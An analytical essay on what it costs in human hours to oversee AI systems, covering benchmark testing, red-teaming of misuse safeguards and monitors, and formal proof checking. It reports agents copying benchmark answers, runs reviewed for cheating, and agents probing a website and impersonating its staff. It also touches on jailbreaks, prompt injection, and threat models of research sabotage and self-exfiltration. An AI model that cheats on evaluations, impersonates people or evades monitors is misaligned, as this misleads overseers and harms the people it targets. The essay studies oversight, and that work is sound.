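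Staffing ratios also don't measure the quality of the help. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Hiring more assistants would have shortened the wait for an answer without making the answer correct.

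## Why does evaluating a model cost more as tests come closer to real work?

Before a company hands work to an AI system, someone has to test how well the system does it. This testing is part of the fixed term F in the equation for total hours. It has a computing cost, for running the model and the machines it works on, and a human cost, for paying people to write the tasks, attempt them to provide a baseline for comparison, grade the answers and read the transcripts. Only the human cost is an oversight cost, but the computing cost limits who can afford to test and how often.

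### What the computing bill buys

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. This took 21,730 rollouts, each a complete attempt by an agent at one task. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 each. Running every test eight times, to see whether agents succeed consistently, would cost about $320,000.

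Costs varied widely around that average. Testing one agent cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark, which involves analysing scientific data, and more than $450 on the most expensive, where agents navigate websites. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web benchmark because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that compares the costs of many benchmarks, reports that one agent cost $1,577 on the web benchmark and reached 40 percent accuracy, while another cost $171 and reached 42 percent. The most expensive run had the highest accuracy on only one of the nine benchmarks.

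One reason is that the cost of a run depends on both the developer's prices and how much text the model processes. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and GPT-5 cost $1.25, but a higher price doesn't mean a model suits a particular task. Results also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude models did better with one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

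Paying for more reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Some failures had causes that more reasoning could not easily fix. On three benchmarks, agents hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Hugging Face reports this figure as 40 percent of all runs, which overstates the problem.

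### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators can make question-and-answer tests much cheaper by asking fewer questions. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Others reduced MMLU, an exam with about 14,000 questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2 percent. Such large cuts are possible because many questions don't help distinguish better models from worse ones. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can leave out any question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong.

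For agents, the comparable method keeps only tasks that agents have solved in 30 to 70 percent of past attempts, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. An agent takes many steps on each task, and any of them can go differently next time, so a ranking based on a few attempts is partly luck. Agent benchmarks also tend to have few tasks. One of the coding benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has 50, which is too few for a hundredfold cut.

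Tests that involve training a model can hardly be shortened. The Well, for example, is a collection of 16 scientific datasets for models that simulate physical and biological systems. To evaluate a new model design, researchers train it on each dataset with five settings, for 12 hours each time. The 80 training runs take 960 hours on a high-end chip and cost about $2,400. Dropping a dataset would save money but leave a whole area of science untested.

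PaperBench has agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. A version that skips running the code costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it can't show whether the replications work.

A shortened test is better for choosing between models than for finding rare faults. A fault that appears in one answer in 500 has an 18 percent chance of showing up in 100 questions, but would almost certainly show up in 14,000.

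### Measuring consistency

One success shows that a model can do a task, but an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. At $1.84 per attempt, that would cost about $550. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an AI research test in which METR let models spend up to $10,000 per run. At that limit, 300 runs would cost $3 million.

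*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured models' consistency on questions that people typically answer in about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered every question six times.

The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. If a model got c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

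(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

The result for a question is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if one is wrong, and 1/15 if two are wrong. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

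The best way to measure consistency depends on how a model fails. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2 percent of its answers wrong. If those errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 answers to a question right about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time because it tended to get a question either always right or always wrong. Asking such a model the same question again reveals little, so evaluators need new variants of the question. Repetition adds to computing costs, but variants add to labor costs because someone has to write and check them. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model always got wrong and half to answers that varied, so a good test needs both variants and repetition.

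The writers produced 1,575 questions to get 544. Four people attempted the original question in each of 315 question families, giving 1,260 answers. At the median time of a minute and a half each, that is about 32 hours of work. The team dropped 64 families because too few people solved the original question, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

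More capable models made the questions harder to write, because the writers kept only those that at least one recent model had failed. As models improve, writers will have to try more ideas to find each usable question, even though the questions stay short.

### Longer tasks need longer baselines

Model capability raises the cost of human labor most directly when evaluators measure time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, which relies on timing people with relevant expertise as they do the tasks. A model that can do longer tasks has to be tested on longer tasks, and METR usually has to pay someone for the time each one takes.

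In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that one programmer's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, since it pays programmers at least $50 an hour. He doubts METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do it, because many would have to quit their jobs to make time.

Failed attempts add to the cost. METR usually averages only the times of people who succeeded, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If METR wants three successes on a task and half of all attempts fail after using the full time, it has to pay for six attempts. These cost a total of $300 for a one-hour task and $48,000 for a 160-hour one.

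Lee estimates that time horizons double every six or seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. If METR kept adding tasks that matched the best model's horizon in length, the cost of timing people on each new task would grow three- to eightfold a year.

Evaluators can reuse a human baseline, however. RE-Bench, an earlier METR test, has seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Human experts made 71 attempts, which took up to 568 hours in total and would cost up to $28,400 at $50 an hour. Hugging Face estimates that one pass through the tasks costs $140 to $840 in computing. METR can compare every new model with the same human results until the tasks become too easy for models. Faster progress therefore raises the cost of human work partly by making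 baselines obsolete sooner.

METR also saves money on some tasks by estimating how long they would take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters. Including it widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14 percent, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Rough baselines therefore seem good enough to track how fast models improve, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular model can do a week's work.

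Having too few long tasks can also make a result very imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test contained too few tasks that the model couldn't do, so running the model more often on the same tasks would not have solved the problem.

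### Setting up tests and reading transcripts

Some of the human work depends little on how long the tasks are. Setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut the work to hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes for AI research work, spending a 40-hour week on each of nine benchmarks would have cost $54,000, more than their leaderboard's entire computing bill.

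Reading what agents did can take far longer. The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 125,000 hours to read them, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Even if nine-tenths of the text were repetition, the rest would take more than 12,000 hours. Kapoor and colleagues instead used language models to search 1,634 transcripts for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

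This search turned up behaviour that accuracy scores did not reveal. In eight cases, agents looked up the correct answer online, in the benchmark's published data or in a paper, instead of working it out. Others booked a flight with the wrong credit card. On a typical web benchmark, an agent that gives up and one that leaks a customer's card details both score zero. The difference matters only to someone who plans to let an agent handle payments, so the intended use is a reason to pay for reading the agents' logs.

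METR has a similar bottleneck. It runs a model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review runs that may have involved cheating.

### How intended use adds to the bill

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer refund requests that would take an employee five minutes each. If a new model's time horizon rises from one hour to twelve, the company doesn't need a longer test, because the requests still take five minutes. But suppose the company wants to let the agent pay refunds without approval, so it needs evidence that the error rate is below 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent. That requires about 600 cases without an error instead of 60. If an employee takes three minutes to grade each case, grading takes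 30 hours instead of 3, even with the same model. Greater ability may have led the company to consider removing approvals, but it needs the extra evidence because it is changing how it uses the agent.

Intended use also determines how realistic a test has to be. METR's earlier time-horizon tests used mostly self-contained tasks, and software could score the results. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when they are scored on their work as a whole. Testing whether a model can do a real job therefore requires people who can judge the result.

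In the research test with the $10,000 limit, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. To estimate the cost of equivalent human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors to the public project on which it based the test. The project's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. According to The Decoder, some of the models' apparent gains were random noise, and some came from shortcuts that would have been useless in practice.

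Testing people working with AI takes new human hours for each model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight working hours to make a program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. With 20 participants, a test like this would take 160 hours, as much as one attempt at METR's hypothetical month-long task. To test the next model, METR could reuse the Opus 4.6 results for comparison but would need new participants.

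Realistic tests may also need supervision. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, includes a report on three incidents in October 2026 involving another organisation's evaluation. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they did not access private data. An exam without internet access would not have carried that risk.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question.

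At that rate, the cost of matching the scores in an eight-run version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would fall from $320,000 to about $25,000 after one year and less than $2,000 after two. The rate is uncertain and varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated declines of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for another. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later.

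The computing cost of testing the newest models may not fall this fast, or at all. The estimate is for a fixed level of performance, but evaluators of the newest models pay those models' current prices and often set longer tasks.

The cost of human work has not fallen comparably. If a programmer takes 160 hours to complete a task, the evaluator still has to pay for 160 hours, however cheap the model becomes. Suppose an evaluation costs $40,000 in computing and $40,000 in human work. If the price of computing falls 13-fold, the total drops to about $43,000, and human work accounts for 93 percent of it.

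Cheaper computing can increase the cost of human review. If an evaluator spends the savings on 13 times as many runs and software flags the same share as suspicious, people have 13 times as many flagged runs to review unless they check only a sample.

Models can take over some of the human work. Kelly and colleagues had a model grade all 58,752 answers to their exam, which would have taken people about 490 hours at 30 seconds each. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3 percent as possibly acceptable. The grading model used reference answers or marking criteria that people had already checked.

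Writing new tests has been harder to delegate to models. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's November 2026 update, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful.

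## What sets the size of a red-teaming effort?

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, so the time they need depends on the model's defences as well as its abilities. Much of the red-teaming that developers disclose tests safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate models that block harmful answers. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different prohibited requests.

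AI companies' staff do some of the red-teaming. The companies also hire outside specialists, such as biologists and security firms, and give government institutes early access. Bounty hunters look for faults in the hope of a prize, and automated systems generate attacks in bulk.

Developers can make testers' hours more productive by giving them better access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers could read a monitoring model's reasoning and see its verdicts in real time, which a real attacker could not do. Setting up such access takes engineers' time, but testers may find more with it in the same number of hours.

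A developer that offers a bounty pays for results instead of hours. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes an OpenAI bounty from April 2026 that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and smaller awards at the company's discretion. Suppose 100 people each spend 20 hours on such a bounty, one wins the $25,000, and the rest get nothing. The developer has paid $12.50 an hour for 2,000 hours of testing. If nobody wins, it may pay no prize money. Bounty payments can therefore greatly understate the human time involved.

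### What developers disclose

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major release. The table shows the red-teaming effort OpenAI disclosed for six releases, most recently in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A GPU-hour here is one hour on an Nvidia A100 chip or the equivalent.

| Date | Model | What testers attacked | Disclosed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological safeguards | 16 experts, total hours not given; 40 hours by the research group FAR.AI |
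| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Many kinds of safeguard | Over 5,000 hours by more than 400 people |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | One monitor for cyber misuse | 3,526 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Biological and cyber safeguards | No total given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Biological and cyber safeguards | Four private organisations for over a month; over 700,000 GPU-hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and cyber safeguards | Four private organisations, time not given; 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the work |

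These figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-5 total covers every campaign for that release, while the GPT-5.3-Codex total covers two campaigns against a single monitor, so the lower number doesn't show that OpenAI cut back. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release but gives no total for human hours. The apparent fall in computing from GPT-5.6 to Astra is also misleading, because the Astra figure covers only one measured part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. Those models had also become more efficient.

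Anthropic's disclosures are no easier to compare. XOOMAR reports in a DEV Community post that an external bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 ran to more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. That figure doesn't include the work of Anthropic's own red-teamers.

Without consistent data over time, nobody can calculate how many extra hours of red-teaming a more capable model receives, or tell whether automated attacks have replaced human testers or given them more to do.

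### How long does a jailbreak take?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how long the institute's experts took to break the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. They broke the first in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. At $150 an hour, the expert time would cost $25 for the first model and over $1,050 for the second.

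The institute attributes improvements like this to extra layers of defence. Across the models it tested, the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort developers had put into them. Better defences can therefore make red-teaming more expensive even if the model's ability and use stay the same. But the two models were anonymous, so they may have come from different companies.

The institute's later work on OpenAI's cyber safeguards shows no such rise. OpenAI reports that the institute took about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex and six hours for GPT-5.5. The institute often needed only hours for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch.

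Those times are hard to compare. The attack on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 78 percent of the test requests, while the one on GPT-5.5 worked on all of them. By GPT-5.6, the institute had tested several versions of OpenAI's safeguards and could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the company's policy. Experience and access may have saved its experts as much time as the stronger defences added.

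Skill also makes a large difference. In one campaign for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or about one every 229 hours. The institute found one in about 10 hours, though it judged success by a different test. OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled groups of testers succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and found no universal jailbreak.

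A large number of hours without a jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose participants in Anthropic's bounty spent all 1,000 hours testing, and would find jailbreaks at a steady average rate. Finding none would be good evidence that testers of that skill need more than about 330 hours per jailbreak on average. A team twenty times faster might still need less than a day.

Finding the first jailbreak also uses only a small part of a red-teaming budget. Developers pay testers to keep looking, and the flaws they find have to be fixed and the fixes tested. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent over four rounds of attacks and repairs.

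### Ability, connections and harm

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in score accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the system that monitors it has not improved along with it.

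A model's capability does affect whether developers think a red-teaming campaign is worth running. OpenAI disclosed 3,526 hours of work on one cyber monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability. Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the next level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

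GPT-5.6's safeguards were tested more intensively than those of any earlier release, even though the model did not reach the Critical level. This may be partly because the model was more capable than earlier ones at the same level. But OpenAI was also releasing three models at once and adding a new kind of monitor, and either would give testers more to do.

The clearest sign that red-teaming effort depends on how people access a model is that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and 80 testing GPT-5. Both tests concerned biological safeguards, and both products used the same monitoring models. One difference was that GPT-5 was the first model with High biological capability that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI also hired 19 biologists, who spent about 380 hours in total attacking GPT-5 through the API. GPT-5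 was also a new model, so API access may not explain all of the extra work.

Connecting a model to other services gives red-teamers new faults to look for, even if the model itself is unchanged. An agent that reads web pages or email may come across hidden instructions from an attacker, a problem called prompt injection. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing GPT-5's connections for prompt injection and reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI doesn't give the hours worked, so we can't tell from this test how much each additional connection adds to the cost of red-teaming.

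The size of a red-teaming effort seems to depend heavily on the possible harm. The UK AI Security Institute found that a single model took much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other prohibited requests. The model's general ability and number of users were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. Developers had put more effort into preventing biological misuse. They may also find biological misuse easier to block, because fewer harmless requests resemble it.

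Severe harms can also justify kinds of testing that would be wasteful elsewhere. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had people without a biology background answer questions about producing biological weapons, with and without the system's help. The results cover 167 hour-long quizzes, more than four times the hours FAR.AI spent on the same product. The study, designed to detect a large improvement in people's answers, didn't find one.

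### What automation changes

Automated systems can generate far more attacks than people can read. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used hundreds of thousands of attempts to test 7,826 harmful goals. Reading 200,000 attempts at one minute each would take a person more than 3,300 hours.

The computing is expensive too. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million. The same sum would buy 7,000 hours of expert time at $150 an hour, which is more than OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.

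Automated search helped OpenAI improve GPT-5.6's defences. The best universal jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further defences. However, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6. Automated search may have removed weaknesses that people would otherwise have found, but expert attackers were still needed.

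People don't have to read most automated or crowdsourced red-teaming attempts. In a public competition on the testing platform Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get prohibited biological information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 good reports. The reports fell into six groups, and OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 60 examples would take 10 hours, while reviewing all the attempts would take more than 4,700. OpenAI found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples and that the other two were grading errors.

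Confirming a finding still takes expert judgement. In the second GPT-5.3-Codex campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports of harmful material that the monitor had missed. OpenAI counted a report only if two expert reviewers agreed, and 132 passed. If each reviewer took 20 minutes per report, the reviews would have added 186 hours, or about 9 percent, to the testers' time. Software that generated ten times as many plausible reports would increase the reviewing time tenfold unless it also filtered them well.

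Developers also need to check public claims that their models' safeguards have been bypassed. Eduard Kovacs of the news site SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic investigated one researcher's claim to have done this with Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model for signs of successful attacks.

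Judging severity is especially hard in cybersecurity, because defenders and criminals use many of the same methods. Anthropic notes that the difference is often who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which an automated grader can't always tell from the text of a conversation. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could reduce the time experts spend on disputes.

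Developers also have to respond to jailbreaks that people find after release. OpenAI has a round-the-clock response team for this. Keeping just one person on duty at all times takes about 8,760 hours a year, well above the 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5. This work makes red-teaming more of an ongoing effort than a one-off task for each release.

### Should budgets follow ability or exposure?

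The main argument for basing red-teaming budgets on a model's abilities is that developers can't learn about rare disasters from experience. Suppose a model would contribute to one catastrophic attack every ten years on average. There would be about a 90 percent chance of no attack in the first year, so developers would learn very little about the risk from a year without one. Red-teamers can look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and a model's measured abilities give some idea of how much harm an attacker could do with it.

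A budget based on ability can also cover risks that arise before release. METR assessed whether GPT-5 could sabotage AI research or copy itself outside its developer's control. It concluded that both were unlikely, but noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI was using the model internally. A budget based on the number of customers would not have funded testing at that earlier stage.

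The argument for basing budgets on exposure is that a weakness does more damage when more people can exploit it, and that connecting a model to new systems creates weaknesses it didn't have on its own. Developers can also learn a lot about frequent, minor misuse from experience. If attackers keep trying to trick an agent into revealing customers' emails, developers can use the logs to decide what red-teamers should test next.

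A simple model combines the two arguments. Suppose that N hours of red-teaming leave an expected harm of A ÷ N, where A is proportional to the number of people who try to misuse the model and to the harm each success would do. If an hour of testing costs c, the total of testing costs and remaining harm is

c × N + A ÷ N

This total is lowest when N = √(A ÷ c). The developer should therefore pay for twice as many hours of testing if there are four times as many attackers or if the model lets each attacker do four times as much harm, and for four times as many hours if both happen. Stronger safeguards would lower A, so they could reduce the amount of testing worth buying even though each remaining jailbreak would take longer to find.

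The exact square root assumes that doubling the hours halves the remaining harm, which is least plausible for models with openly published weights. The UK AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its monitors, so spending more hours attacking those safeguards would prevent little harm. The developer would do better to have experts test what the model can do without the safeguards.

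## When does cheap checking break the link between ability and oversight cost?

Someone who checks every step of a mathematical proof knows that the theorem follows, whereas red-teamers can search for a jailbreak for months and still not know whether one exists. The ease of checking therefore affects oversight cost separately from a model's ability and from how people use its work. It determines t, the time per check, in the equation for total hours. If software can do the whole check, t could stay close to zero however capable the model becomes.

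Mathematics is a good test of this idea because AI systems solved many famous open problems in 2026 and software did much of the checking.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so checking a proof is no harder for people when its author is more capable.

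Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean used to take experts a long time, but AI agents now do most of it. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how agents translated a 145-page research paper into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours, using subscriptions that cost $200 each. Running the check can require a powerful computer, but this adds little to the human hours. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

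People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

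Some statements take much longer to read than a two-line one. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. At a minute per line, an expert would need about 93 hours to read those definitions, compared with more than 4,000 hours for all the code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

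It is worth reading Lean code to check that it states the theorem the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. In November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their committee of five was comparing the definitions in another OpenAI proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

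The checker can also have faults. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also got past an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and running them through a stricter tool. One repair to the kernel applies to every later proof, so this kind of oversight takes little work per result.

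*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written proof that came with it. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

### Two proofs that people didn't have to read first

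The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Suppose that either nearly all of a puzzle's constraints can hold at once or hardly any can. The conjecture implies that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. In January 2026, the computer scientist William Gasarch expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released one in October.

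This proof was easier to check than it should have been if oversight cost simply followed ability, because it came with a Lean version. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, reports that the Lean version covers the full statement in 475 files. It also reports that the code proves several major earlier theorems from scratch, so nobody has to take those on trust.

Understanding the proof was much harder. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that people seemed to have understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to assemble one key claim from pieces scattered across the paper.

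Specialists have been slow to rely on the result. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) knew of no independent verification, so on 1 December their paper, *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, still marked which of its theorems depend on the conjecture. General distrust of AI mathematics is unlikely to be the reason, since they had used Astra to obtain their own results.

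People understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture sooner. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean accepted it. Four Stanford and MIT researchers, who had settled a special case in August, read the proof and wrote a shorter explanation for experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson explains that by 8 November he believed the result because Lean had certified it and these experts had understood it, although he didn't yet understand it himself.

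His two reasons require very different amounts of human work. Once somebody has checked the statement, any number of people can rely on the same Lean certificate. Expert understanding took the time of four people who already knew the problem unusually well, and few of OpenAI's 722 papers will be read by such people soon. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours per result. If an expert needed two weeks to understand each paper, reading all of them once would take about 29 years of full-time work.

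The longest proofs are too long for people to read every line. The Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). One person reading a line every five seconds would need about twelve working years to finish it.

AI may also make proofs easier to understand. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, writes that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer account of the Unique Games proof and got one. A clear explanation still takes hours to absorb, and readers can't be sure that it matches the formal proof.

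DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think that looking for easier ways to establish correctness misses the point. In 1979 they argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by criticising, reworking and using it, all of which takes scarce human attention. They now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution". That seems too harsh for a theorem that people only want to apply, since an engineer can use a correct formula without knowing its proof. The criticism is stronger for research mathematics, where a proof is often valuable because its ideas help with the next problem.

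### Peer review at STOC 2027

Conference reviewers have to judge whether a result matters as well as whether it is true. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure to AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The programme committee limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public and ended anonymity. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Even with the limit, the total exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions the committee had thought it reasonable to expect. Other conferences grew too, and submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

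Suppose each paper gets three five-hour reviews. Reviewing 800 papers would take 12,000 hours, and 1,665 would take about 25,000. The committee has 99 members, or about one for every 17 papers at the higher count, so it will need many outside reviewers. If every paper came with a perfect Lean proof, reviewers could skip the search for errors, but they would still have to compare the result with earlier work and decide whether it merits acceptance.

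Each submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. Watching all of them once would take almost 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The rule moves some of the work to authors, who have to spend hours preparing the talk. It also gives reviewers a fairly quick test of whether the authors understand their paper, although a good speaker could learn to explain a result that an AI system found.

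STOC's experience is better evidence that use drives oversight cost than that ability does. AI made papers easier to produce, people submitted twice as many, and the time needed to judge each paper's importance didn't fall enough to offset the increase.

### Which software flaws should people fix first?

Some claims about software are almost as easy to check as a formal proof. If an AI system reports a flaw and supplies an input that makes the program crash, an engineer can confirm the flaw by running the program on that input. But maintainers then still have to work out how serious the flaw is, repair it without breaking anything else, and get users to install the new version.

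These later steps are now under strain. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities from January to mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

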